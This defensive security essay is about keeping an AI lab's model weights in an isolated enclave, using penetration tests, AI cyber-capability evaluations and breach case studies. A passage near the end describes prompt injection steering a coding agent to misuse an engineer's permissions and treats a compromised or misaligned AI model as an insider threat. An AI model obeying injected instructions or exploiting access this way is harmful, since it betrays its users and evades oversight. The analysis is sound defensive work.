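The testers found no easy way into the first operator's network among more than three million internet addresses, and they could not crack the passwords of any of the 610 service accounts they examined. They got in by sending tailored emails to a few employees. The operator had divided its network by site and, at one site, into a public and a private part. Only the servers that verify logins could communicate between those two parts, so the testers took over these servers and used them to cross.

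Nobody had noticed the testers when they began 13 deliberately conspicuous actions, such as sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data. CISA recorded no reaction to ten of these. The strongest barriers were close to the targets, where the operator had put sensitive systems in separate networks and required a second proof of identity for some of them. The testers had a plan for getting around the barriers at one target when their three months ran out, a time limit that a state intruder would not have had.

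At the federal agency, separate logins rather than network restrictions held the testers back. Internal servers could connect to almost any other machine. After the testers obtained Windows logins by other means, they showed that they could cross between the Windows and Solaris sides undetected. Several firewalls on the Solaris side were misconfigured or had been switched off by accident.

The agency also had jump hosts, some of them assigned to particular types of administrator. But server administrators sometimes shared one with administrators of the entire Windows network. The testers took over a shared jump host and, after a Windows network administrator signed in, gained control of that network. They then reached sensitive servers that had no noticeable extra protection.

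The agency also kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days, so investigators might find no trace of how an intruder had entered a year earlier. A bug once caused an implant to send out 8 gigabytes in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag the traffic. At that rate, stealing the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example would take 250 afternoons.

In the third case, the testers entered through a remote-control program that an outside security tester had apparently left on a web server. The defenders responded after CISA reported the program to them, and over several weeks they reduced the testers' access to four machines. The organizers then told the defenders to stop responding and only watch, so the final results overstate what the testers could have achieved against continued resistance.

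Even then, the testers could not find a way to the network with the industrial control devices. They took over administrators' workstations and hoped somebody would connect one to a more sensitive network, but they never received a signal from such a network. They did open an operator's dashboard and could alter data from the devices. It is unclear whether the device network was isolated or the testers had missed a route in the time available.

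In a test at the same operator, a filter probably blocked the testers' first attempt to send out a gigabyte of data, but they succeeded by sending it in 100-megabyte pieces. A limit on the size of each transfer therefore can't replace the SL5 draft's cap on total outgoing data as a defense against weight theft.

Three organizations are too few to estimate how often segmentation works, and none was an AI company. Still, the testers took over large office networks in all three cases, and the obstacle that slowed or stopped them was usually a separate login or a missing network connection near the target.

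### AI models on simulated company networks

People carried out the CISA tests over months, but AI models can now do some of this work by themselves. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two simulated networks that AISI uses to measure this ability. One represents a company's office network and requires a chain of 32 steps, and the other represents an industrial control system and requires seven.

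In the office simulation, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that models got further with more computing power per attempt, with no sign of the improvement leveling off.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the office attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. No model had completed the industrial attack before. GPT-5.5 completed the office attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

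In February, AISI estimated from a separate set of shorter hacking tasks that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, the length would nearly triple between May and December.

Such attempts are also cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts AISI's cost for a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about seven months behind the best closed ones on the office simulation. An attacker could therefore soon have similar abilities without depending on a company that might detect the misuse and close the account.

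The simulations are much easier than a real intrusion in some respects. The networks are small, and the model starts with access to one machine. AISI notes that the simulations have no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also built a working path into each network, so the results show that models can follow a long path but not that they can cross a boundary where no path exists.

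An intruder's speed matters most where segmentation is meant to delay them until somebody notices. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each day. An intruder who needs 60 days to reach the cluster has about a 5% chance of arriving unnoticed, while one who needs five days has a 77% chance.

That calculation assumes that working faster doesn't raise an intruder's daily chance of being detected. An AI model that packs two months of activity into five days may set off many more alarms each day. If the chance of detection depends on the number of actions, speed doesn't help the intruder. Speed helps more when a person has to read the alarms, and some of the defenders in the CISA tests did not read theirs.

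A company could set its alarms to cut connections automatically, but a false alarm might then halt an expensive training run. The defenders in the third CISA test faced a similar problem, because shutting down one compromised server would have taken hundreds of other systems offline.

If no link exists, the weights are protected however fast an intruder works, but cheap AI labor makes it easier to search for links that the company has forgotten. Defenders can use AI to search too. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of the institute's own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. An AI company could run such a search before its enclave opens and repeat it after every exception. It can also give its models the full configuration of every machine, which an intruder would have to piece together.

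## Shared identity systems

Suppose the invented company runs such a search and removes every forgotten link, so that the only way into the cluster is the jump host where engineers sign in. If the office directory still determines who counts as an engineer, an intruder who controls the directory can sign in there too, and the firewalls will allow the connection because it uses the route the company intended.

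The servers may depend on the directory for settings as well as logins. In many company networks, machines that belong to a directory regularly fetch their settings from it, and directory administrators can use those settings to install software on all of them. The firewalls must allow this traffic for the machines to work properly. In CISA's 2022 test, the testers crossed between the two parts of a divided site through the servers that verify logins.

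### One login, step by step

An engineer connects to the jump host from a company laptop to restart a failed training job. The jump host passes the request to the single sign-on service, which checks the engineer's password and hardware key against the directory. The service also uses a device-management system to check whether the laptop belongs to the company and has the latest updates.

If the checks pass, the service issues a token, a short digital statement that names the user and expires after a set time. The service signs the token with a secret signing key. The jump host checks the signature, confirms that the user is in the cluster-admins group, and opens the session.

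An engineer with access to the cluster lost a hardware key last month. A help-desk employee confirmed the engineer's identity on a video call and registered a new key, so access to the cluster also depends on the help desk.

| Point of trust | Its job in the login | What an intruder who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | Lists accounts and how each proves its identity | Create an account, or attach a new key to an old one |
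| Single sign-on | Checks each login | Approve a login that failed the check |
| Device check | Keeps out unknown computers | Register the intruder's computer as a company laptop |
| Token and signing key | Show that the check took place | Reuse a copied token, or forge tokens for anyone |
| Group membership | Separates engineers from other staff | Add a recruiter's account to cluster-admins |
| Account recovery | Readmits people who lose a key | Register the intruder's key to an engineer's account |

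An intruder who steals a signing key has every user's access until the company replaces the key, even if all users change their passwords, whereas a stolen token gives one engineer's access, perhaps for a few hours.

### The clean source principle

Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* sets out the clean source principle, which requires every security dependency of a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Microsoft counts anything that controls a system as a dependency, so the principle also applies to whatever controls that dependency. If the jump host depends on the directory, and an administrator manages the directory from a laptop, that laptop needs at least as much protection as the jump host.

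Most companies would find it hard to list every control relationship in their existing directories. Microsoft notes that these directories have grown over decades and have many thousands of control relationships, some of which loop back on themselves. This favors a new enclave, because a new directory with a few dozen users has few such relationships and the company can write all of them down.

Administrative tiers apply this principle. In the traditional scheme, tier 0 contains the directory and anything that can control it, tier 1 contains servers and applications, and tier 2 contains staff laptops. Administrators have a separate account for each tier and never use a tier 0 account on a lower-tier machine, where an intruder might steal its credentials. The federal agency in CISA's 2023 test broke this rule by letting administrators of its whole Windows network share a jump host with server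 administrators.

Microsoft now describes three levels of protection: enterprise, specialized and privileged. It accepts personal devices only at the enterprise level, where the assets are worth less. It also disagrees with vendors who say their access-management products make up for an insecure device. The IT website Petri applies the same reasoning to jump hosts, whose security depends on the computers that connect to them.

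Microsoft is skeptical of relying on firewalls to protect privileged accounts, because its incident responders consistently see network defenses fail to stop attacks on them. Describing its own practice, Microsoft writes that using one persistent identity across all environments caused little concern while the company had strict network boundaries. Once cloud computing removed those boundaries, one stolen identity could give access to every environment.

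Microsoft sells identity products, and its responders mostly see networks whose defenses have already failed. Network barriers and identity barriers both delayed CISA's testers, so a company has reason to separate its networks as well as its identities.

### Shared, linked and separate directories

Suppose 40 engineers are allowed into the enclave, and the office directory has six administrators, 15 help-desk employees who can reset logins, and four applications, including the personnel system, that can change group memberships. If the enclave uses the office directory, an intruder can get in by taking over any of these 65 accounts, although 25 of them belong to people or programs that don't need access to the enclave.

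The company could instead give the enclave its own directory and link it to the office directory by a one-way trust, in which one directory accepts logins that the other has checked, but not the reverse. If the enclave accepts office logins, engineers can keep a single account while the enclave maintains its own groups. The four applications can no longer add anyone to those groups. But the office administrators and the help desk can still reset an engineer's login and use it, which leaves 61 accounts that could let an intruder in.

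If the office directory trusts the enclave's directory but not the reverse, office accounts can't log in to the enclave. However, an engineer who uses an enclave login on an office laptop, which this arrangement allows, may expose it to an intruder there. If neither directory trusts the other, enclave logins don't work in the office, so engineers have less reason to enter them on office laptops.

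| Design | Office accounts that open the enclave | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directory | 65 | Anyone who controls the directory controls the enclave's logins |
| Enclave accepts office logins | 61 | The office can still reset engineers' logins |
| Office accepts enclave logins | 0 | Engineers use enclave logins on office machines |
| Separate directories | 0 | People recreate a link between the two |

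Under the clean source principle, a shared directory would need as much protection as the weights. A company aiming for SL5 would have to guard its help desk and personnel system against the most capable states, so removing the cluster's dependency on the shared directory is much more practical.

An intruder who controls a shared directory can also defeat two-person approval by posing as both approvers. The SL5 draft's option of splitting a secret between two people would still work if each person kept their part on hardware that the intruder could not replace through the directory.

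An air gap rules out a live connection to the office directory, but the enclave's administrators still need to know who should have access. If they create accounts from requests in the office ticket system, an intruder can submit a request for an engineer who does not exist. The company can prevent this by enrolling people in person and checking them against its vetting records. Under the SL5 draft, anyone posing as the engineer would also have to enter a guarded room.

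### Storm-0558

In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading other organizations' email on Microsoft's servers. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the report of a US government inquiry, the group reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

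The intruders forged tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys through one shared service, and developers of its mail system wrongly assumed that a software library would distinguish between them. As a result, the intruders could use the key to open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft found no sign that they had entered the identity system itself.

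Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so entirely that year after a major outage linked to the procedure. Had it continued, the stolen key would have been useless by 2023, no matter how the group obtained it. An AI company can likewise protect itself against earlier thefts by creating new keys when its enclave opens.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert it had written itself. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only with a premium license.

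Microsoft then had to explain how the key had left an isolated production network that resembled an enclave. Employees needed background checks, dedicated accounts and special workstations to use that network, and they could not read email or browse the web there. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this explanation in September:

1. A signing system crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, an automatic record of its memory, wrongly included the key.
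2. The dump went from the isolated network to a debugging environment on the office network, which was connected to the internet.
3. Storm-0558 took over the office account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.
4. The group copied the key from the dump.

Microsoft had no logs of the copying but called this the most probable route. If Microsoft was right, the intruders never had to enter the isolated network, because its debugging process had moved the key to the office network.

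Soon after publishing this explanation, Microsoft realized it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It acknowledged the error to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public explanation until March 12, 2024. Even then, its leading hypothesis was that an operational error had let the key out and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account.

The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. It was still investigating nine months after the discovery.

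Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 broke into an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, a networking company, before Microsoft bought the firm in April 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a company login without noticing that the device was compromised. The group captured a token and used it in 2021 to enter Microsoft's office network, where it looked for documents about identity systems.

If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is correct, a foothold gained at another company before April 2020 helped intruders read the State Department's email three years later. The office intrusion may have contributed nothing if an insider took the key. The case therefore doesn't prove that intruders crossed from an office network to an isolated one, though it does show how much access one stolen key can give.

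A signing key is only a few kilobytes, so a single careless transfer can expose it. An ordinary crash dump could leak the key to an enclave, although it would not leak the terabytes of weights inside.

The group had been interested in such keys for years. The Board reports that Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a series of break-ins at Google and other companies in 2009. That group looked for the engineers who developed account-login software and for the places where companies managed their keys. Intruders can find this information in an office network before they have access to the keys.

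### Midnight Blizzard

Microsoft discovered an intrusion on January 12, 2024, by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, which was also behind the SolarWinds operation. Microsoft (2024) dated the start of the attack to late November 2023, about seven weeks before the discovery.

The intruders began with an old test tenant. A tenant is an organization's directory in Microsoft's cloud, with its accounts and applications. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) explains that they tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts, making few attempts so as not to trigger a block. They sent the attempts through internet addresses that ordinary people also used. They eventually got into an account that required no second proof of identity.

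From there, they took over an old test application that had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to corporate mailboxes. They read the email of senior executives and of employees in the legal and cybersecurity teams, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

Microsoft broke the clean source principle by letting a neglected test application control access to its executives' email. The company's rules for new tenants would have required multifactor authentication, but nobody had applied them to the tenant that held the application.

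In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the intruders had reached source code, production systems or AI systems. By March, Microsoft (2024) had found that they had used information from the stolen email to enter some source-code repositories and internal systems. The email contained several kinds of secrets, including some shared between Microsoft and its customers. In April, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02* (2024), on the theft of federal agencies' correspondence with Microsoft.

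As of March, Microsoft had still found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers, so the separation between those systems and the corporate network may have held. An AI company would be in a worse position if an engineer had ever emailed a colleague a login for the enclave.

### Microsoft's efforts to separate its systems

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, in late 2023. In May 2024, Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set the goal of eliminating every way an intruder could use identities to move between tenants, environments and clouds. By April 2025, the program had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

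Some of Microsoft's changes address the weaknesses in the Storm-0558 case. Microsoft moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices designed to use keys without revealing them, and now replaces the keys automatically. It also moved its consumer signing service to machines that use confidential computing. By November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens used it too.

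Other changes reduce the risk from forgotten tenants and applications with excessive permissions, like those in the Midnight Blizzard case. For example, an application that needs to read certain document sites now receives permission for only those sites (Microsoft, 2025). The program to reduce broad permissions was 78% complete in November 2025.

The table combines figures from Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the 2025 updates and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026).

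| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in that resists phishing | 92% of employee productivity accounts, April 2025 | 99.97% of user and device pairs, July 2026 |
| Credentials isolated between environments | About 94%, April 2025 | 98.7%, July 2026 |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000, September 2024 | 1.4 million, July 2026 |
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million, September 2024 | 6.3 million by April 2025, and 560,000 more by November |

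The share of credentials that were isolated rose by about four percentage points between April and November 2025, but by less than one point in the next eight months. If Microsoft had 100,000 credentials of this kind, 1,300 would still not be isolated. The percentage does not indicate which systems those 1,300 could be used to access.

The program as a whole has also progressed gradually. In April 2025, Microsoft reported that five of the program's 28 objectives were nearly complete. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three that have reached their target and three that are nearly complete.

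An AI company building an enclave has a much easier task than Microsoft, which is separating systems that have grown together for decades while more than a billion customers depend on them. Microsoft's program also covers much besides identity. A new directory for a few hundred people starts with no forgotten tenants, though it could acquire them later. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* describes removing unused tenants and old settings as difficult, and preventing such risks from returning unnoticed as harder.

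### Why people reconnect separate identities

Separate identities are inconvenient and take work to maintain. Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance on isolating tenants that administration becomes more complex at first and that organizations with several tenants may need to link their logins. Microsoft also says that stricter controls on access to source code involve hardware tokens, dedicated workstations, changes to people's routines and ongoing management of exemptions.

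The equipment is cheap compared with training a large model. Giving 240 people each a $3,000 computer and two $50 hardware keys would cost $744,000, just under 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The larger burden is the time engineers lose and the staff needed to run a second directory around the clock. Microsoft warns that overly strict security drives people to work outside approved systems.

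An engineer who needs a second password for the enclave may reuse the office one. An intruder who captured that password years earlier could then try it as soon as the enclave opened. The company can avoid this by issuing hardware keys instead of passwords. Microsoft does something similar for its software by issuing short-lived tokens, so that programs have no permanent password to leak. The enclave would have to issue such tokens from its own identity service, since an intruder in the office network might control the office's service.

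Administrators may also copy group memberships from the office directory to the enclave every night, so that people who leave the company lose access promptly. But if an intruder adds an account to the right office group, the nightly copy may give that account access to the enclave. It would be safer to let the office directory remove people from the enclave's groups automatically but never add them. An intruder could still lock engineers out, but could not use the directory to get in.

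Emergency accounts are harder to do without, because a failure in the enclave's directory could lock out everyone who knows how to repair it. Microsoft recommends keeping two such accounts with permanent top-level rights. If administrators store the logins in the office password manager, an intruder in the office network can take over the enclave's most powerful accounts. The company could instead keep the logins in a safe inside the guarded room, require two people to open it, and raise an alarm whenever somebody uses one of the accounts.

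The objection is therefore a reason to keep checking a separate directory, not to share one. If the enclave has any connection to the office, the company could disconnect the office directory for a day and see what stops working in the enclave. This test would expose a forgotten live link, but not a reused password or an emergency login stored in an office password manager.

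## Shared engineers and their laptops

Even if the invented company passes that test and finds no reused passwords, about forty engineers still work on both sides of the gap. An engineer might read email in the office in the morning and restart a training job in the enclave in the afternoon. Their work requires legitimate access to both networks. An intruder who can act through this engineer does not need a forgotten cable or a forged login to reach the enclave.

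### Three ways to equip an engineer

The cheapest arrangement is to give each engineer one laptop for both office work and cluster access. An intruder on that laptop can record what the engineer types, watch the screen and wait for a connection to the jump host. Once the engineer connects, the intruder can send commands through the open session, and those commands will come from an authorized machine and account.

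An extra login factor, such as a hardware key, does not stop an intruder who already controls the engineer's laptop. The key shows that the engineer was present when the session began, and afterwards the cluster relies on a token. If the company makes tokens expire after an hour, the intruder can take a new one at the next login. If it ties each token to one machine, a copied token will not work elsewhere, but the intruder can still work from the laptop. The company could also require a touch of the hardware key for every sensitive command. To get that touch, the intruder would have to show the engineer a harmless command and send a different one.

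Using a second computer for the enclave keeps the session off the office laptop. But if the engineer uses the same login on both machines, an intruder in the office network can still capture the password. The password helps the intruder only if they can reach a login prompt for the enclave and get past any second factor.

If the engineer uses a separate computer, login and room for the enclave, nothing on the office laptop gives access to it. The intruder can still read the engineer's calendar and send messages from a manager's account, perhaps asking the engineer to run a particular command in the enclave that afternoon.

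| Arrangement | What an intruder gets from the office laptop | What the intruder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| One laptop for both | The engineer's open session in the cluster | Nothing more to enter, though other controls may limit what the session can do |
| Two devices, one login | The password | A reachable login prompt and any second factor |
| Separate devices, logins and rooms | Knowledge of the engineer's work, and a way to send false requests | An engineer who is deceived, bribed or coerced, or another route |

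### LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores customers' logins in encrypted vaults. The fullest account of its 2022 breach is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), by the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO.

LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud. Reading them required an access key for the storage, a storage key that LastPass kept in encrypted form with its source code, and a third key to decrypt the storage key. Only four senior engineers had that last key, which they kept in their own work vaults. As in an enclave, few people could open the backups, and no single stolen item was enough to read them.

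An intruder collected the pieces from two computers:

1. By August 11, 2022, an intruder had taken over a software developer's company laptop. The intruder entered the development environment behind the developer, who had already passed the extra login check, and copied 14 of about 200 source-code repositories. These contained the encrypted storage key.
2. On August 12, an intruder broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers through an outdated version of Plex, a media-streaming program. A keylogger, which records typing, captured the engineer's master password.
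3. The intruder skipped the extra login check with a stolen cookie, a small browser file that marked the computer as trusted. The engineer's work vault contained the two missing keys.
4. Between August 19 and September 22, the intruder copied the backups.

The engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work account, so one master password opened both. Employees needed a company laptop, a VPN and a second factor to reach LastPass's internal network from home, but they could open their work vaults over the internet from personal devices. The engineer's work vault held the keys to the backups, so those keys were easier to reach than the internal network.

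LastPass noticed the first intrusion through an automatic alert on August 11. It replaced the developer's laptop, rebuilt the development environment over six weeks and changed the storage access keys between August 16 and 18. None of this removed the intruder from the other engineer's home computer, and on August 20 the intruder exported the contents of that engineer's vault.

Another alert on October 15 went to an email list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister company, and LastPass's security team did not hear of it until November 2.

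The intruder obtained the email addresses of about 1.6 million UK customers and the encrypted vault contents of about 1.2 million. The ICO, which fined LastPass £1,228,283, saw no evidence that anyone had decrypted the vaults, although TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach.

LastPass's chief executive said that the intruder had used data from the first intrusion to target the second employee, according to The Record. *LastPass breach update* (2023), a security researcher's blog post, says the intruder learned from the first intrusion that only four engineers had the keys, and went after one of them. The ICO had no evidence confirming that one person or group carried out both intrusions. If the researcher is right, the intruder used access to ordinary work systems to learn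 whom to pursue, but did so within days rather than years.

Stolen keys can remain useful for years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes intruders who entered an organization in late 2025 with Amazon access keys. Investigators suspected that the keys had first leaked in a 2022 incident at an unnamed password-management provider. This is another reason to issue new keys when an enclave opens.

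### The theft from Bybit, 2025

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit through Safe{Wallet}, a supplier whose website Bybit used to manage a wallet. Several authorized people at Bybit had to approve each transfer from this wallet.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports the findings of Safe{Wallet} and the security firm Mandiant, and Elastic's *Bit ByBit* assembles a chronology from several investigations:

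- **February 4:** A Safe{Wallet} developer downloaded a project that posed as a stock-investment simulator. It gave the hackers control of the developer's Mac.
- **February 5:** The hackers used the developer's session tokens to enter Safe{Wallet}'s Amazon cloud account. They tried to register a login device of their own but failed.
- **February 5 to 17:** They explored the cloud account.
- **February 19:** Malicious code was on the Safe{Wallet} website by this date. It was written to change transfers from Bybit's wallet and leave other customers' alone.
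- **February 21:** Bybit's staff approved a transfer that handed the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers then removed their code from the website.

The developer was one of very few people at Safe{Wallet} with such extensive access. The company required a second login factor, but the hackers bypassed it by using sessions that the developer had already opened. According to Elastic, each token expired after 12 hours. That limit did not protect Safe{Wallet}, presumably because the hackers could take new tokens from the Mac or had found another way to stay in the cloud account.

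The hackers timed their activity to the developer's working hours to make it less conspicuous, but they connected through a commercial VPN from a computer that identified itself as running Kali Linux, a system made for security testers. Safe{Wallet} could have blocked those connections by accepting tokens only from the developer's Mac. The hackers would then have had to send their commands through that Mac.

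Bybit (2025) said its infrastructure was intact. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which promotes the wallet's technology, said outside researchers had found no flaws in the wallet's contracts or the website's source code. Bybit's network had therefore kept the hackers out, but they still took the money because Bybit's staff relied on a website that could be changed using one developer's access. In early March, Bybit's chief executive said 77% of the funds were still traceable but only 3% were frozen.

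The theft is strong evidence that a state can use one engineer to get around good defenses. It is weaker evidence that early intrusions matter, because the known foothold, the infection of the developer's computer, began only 17 days before the theft. A state could attack an AI company's engineers just as quickly after an enclave opened.

### OpenAI, May 2026

On May 11, 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP released poisoned versions of TanStack, a set of free software components used by many web developers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports 84 malicious files in 42 TanStack packages, and more than 170 compromised packages across the wider campaign that day.

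OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the malware infected two employee devices in the company's corporate environment. The attackers entered some of the source-code repositories that these two employees could open and stole a limited number of credentials.

The repositories also held signing certificates, which computers and phones use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no sign of misuse, but as a precaution it began replacing the certificates and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by June 12. It also isolated the devices, ended user sessions, replaced the credentials in the affected repositories and hired an outside forensics firm.

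OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems, customer data or intellectual property. It had been introducing stricter settings since an earlier supply-chain attack in March. These would have stopped the malicious download, but the two devices had not received them yet.

People who worry about early footholds can cite the OpenAI incident, in which two ordinary employee devices had access to signing certificates. An enclave that runs only signed code depends on its signing keys. If a company kept those keys in an office repository, malware on an engineer's laptop could let an intruder approve programs for the enclave. OpenAI's certificates were for consumer apps, so the incident does not show that its training systems had this weakness.

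Supporters of the enclave can point out that the damage apparently stopped at the repositories, though the attackers may never have tried to go further. OpenAI could also replace everything the attackers might have taken, which is impossible with stolen weights. FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes a criminal group that steals credentials on a large scale and extorts its victims. Its malware copies itself from one software project to the next, so OpenAI was one of many victims of a mass campaign. A patient state intruder might have taken the same credentials quietly, without using malware that security firms were looking for.

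The FBI expects criminals to use credentials from these campaigns long after the original theft. OpenAI's replacement of stolen credentials should protect it from this, provided that it found them all. TeamPCP has reached other AI developers too. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, lists source code from Mistral AI among the data the group has stolen.

A similar infection went much further at another organization. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* describes a case in which a poisoned package stole login tokens from a developer's workstation. One token gave the intruder access to the organization's code repositories. The intruder then used the cloud's trust in the organization's code-hosting service to obtain temporary cloud credentials and take control of production systems. According to Google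 Cloud, the intruder went from the developer's machine to full control in less than 72 hours. The two victims may have differed mainly in what their repositories were allowed to do.

### Coding agents as shared users

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and acts on the results without waiting for a person at each step. If an engineer starts one on a laptop under their own account, it can open the engineer's files and use the engineer's sessions. This gives the agent the engineer's access to both the office network and the training cluster, and its activity may be hard to distinguish from the engineer's.

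An intruder who controls the laptop can tell the agent to search for passwords and try them. An intruder without access to the laptop can hide instructions in a web page or code comment and wait for the agent to read them, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent may then carry out the instructions using the engineer's permissions.

The 72-hour intrusion is the closest evidence from the 2026 reports. Google Cloud writes that the intruders used language models to automate the search for credentials and the move from the developer's machine to the cloud. It calls this a form of "living off the land", in which intruders use legitimate tools instead of bringing their own. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 13 H1 2026 Is Out* (2026) quotes Google's advice to watch language models as closely as administrators' command-line tools. The post itself equates every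 prompt injection against an agent with remote code execution, the ability to run programs on a victim's machine.

That warning is fair for an agent with unrestricted command-line access, but too strong for one that can only edit a few files. Google Cloud also calls the AI-assisted part of the intrusion "attempted", so it is unclear how much the models contributed. The case shows that AI can help an intruder exploit a developer's access, but not that an agent can lead an intruder into an isolated cluster.

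In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues count a compromised or misaligned AI model as an insider threat, but leave specific protections against it for later versions. In the meantime, a company can give each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer and a separate activity log. Agents in the office should have no access to enclave sessions. No agent should be able to give the second approval for an operation on the weights, because an intruder who deceived one engineer's agent could then complete the request alone.

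### Dedicated machines and guarded rooms

A company can avoid the risk of a shared laptop by giving engineers dedicated administration machines, which they use only to manage the enclave. These machines have no email, chat or general web browsing. The Plex attack on the LastPass engineer would have failed against such a machine because Plex would not have been installed.

Banning personal devices is a weaker measure. The ICO found that a ban would have significantly reduced the risk at LastPass but not removed it, and noted that the first victim was using a company laptop. An intruder still has many ways into a company laptop that is also used for email and downloading software projects.

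Shortcuts can undo the benefit of a dedicated administration machine. To avoid buying a second computer, a company might run the administration environment in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the office laptop. But the laptop still handles the keyboard and screen, so an intruder who controls it can read every password typed and alter every command. The same is true if an engineer uses the office laptop to connect to a separate administration machine by remote desktop. Administration machines are also exposed if the office's device-management system controls them.

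Guarded rooms make a stolen login useless to someone who cannot get inside. The SL5 draft lets only staff at the highest of its five sensitivity levels enter unescorted. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one level below, needs a constant escort, and the company must log what they do.

Keeping the required two authorized people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. The invented company's forty engineers could cover four rooms at most. To staff more rooms, the company would have to authorize more people, which would give a foreign intelligence service more people to approach.

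A guarded room also cannot stop an engineer from bringing in false instructions. If the engineer takes tasks from the office ticket system, an intruder can add a false one. The company could keep the enclave's task list inside the enclave and have engineers confirm unusual requests face to face.

### Two-person approval

The Bybit theft shows how an intruder can get past a second approver. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that Bybit's approvers thought they were reviewing a routine internal transfer. More approvers would have helped little if they had all relied on the same altered website.

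Each approver therefore needs an independent way to see what the machine will do. In an enclave, the second engineer could use a separately managed computer that displays the exact command and its destination. This works best for simple requests, such as copying a named file to a named drive. A training program with thousands of lines is much harder to check, and an engineer who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them closely.

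Two engineers can also conspire. The NIST guidance that the SL5 draft adopts suggests rotating approval duties, so that a recruited engineer cannot count on the same partner every time. In a team of four, rotation offers little protection, because any two people will soon be paired again.

### Vetting staff

The checks and obligations in the SL5 draft increase with a job's sensitivity level, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5:

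| Level | Added obligations | Repeat screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | Every 18 months at level 1 |
| 3 | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs | At intervals between those for levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Give notice of travel; interviews with the employee and with references | At intervals between those for levels 1 and 5 |
| 5 | Follow rules for custodians of the weights; accept restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

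A change of role or a warning sign can also trigger a new check, but a company generally does not know which employees a foreign intelligence service has approached.

According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Officials had also suggested barring foreign employees from work on the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. Such a ban would exclude many of the people who build these models, and it would not address the risk from citizens who are in debt or under threat.

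Malicious insiders started 7% of the cloud intrusions that Google's investigators handled in the second half of 2025. Some of these insiders were North Koreans who had obtained jobs under stolen identities. In other cases, criminals paid contractors for browser logs containing session cookies, so the contractors did not have to reveal a password. Such cookies would be of little use against an enclave that accepts logins only from inside a guarded room.

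### Learning whom to recruit

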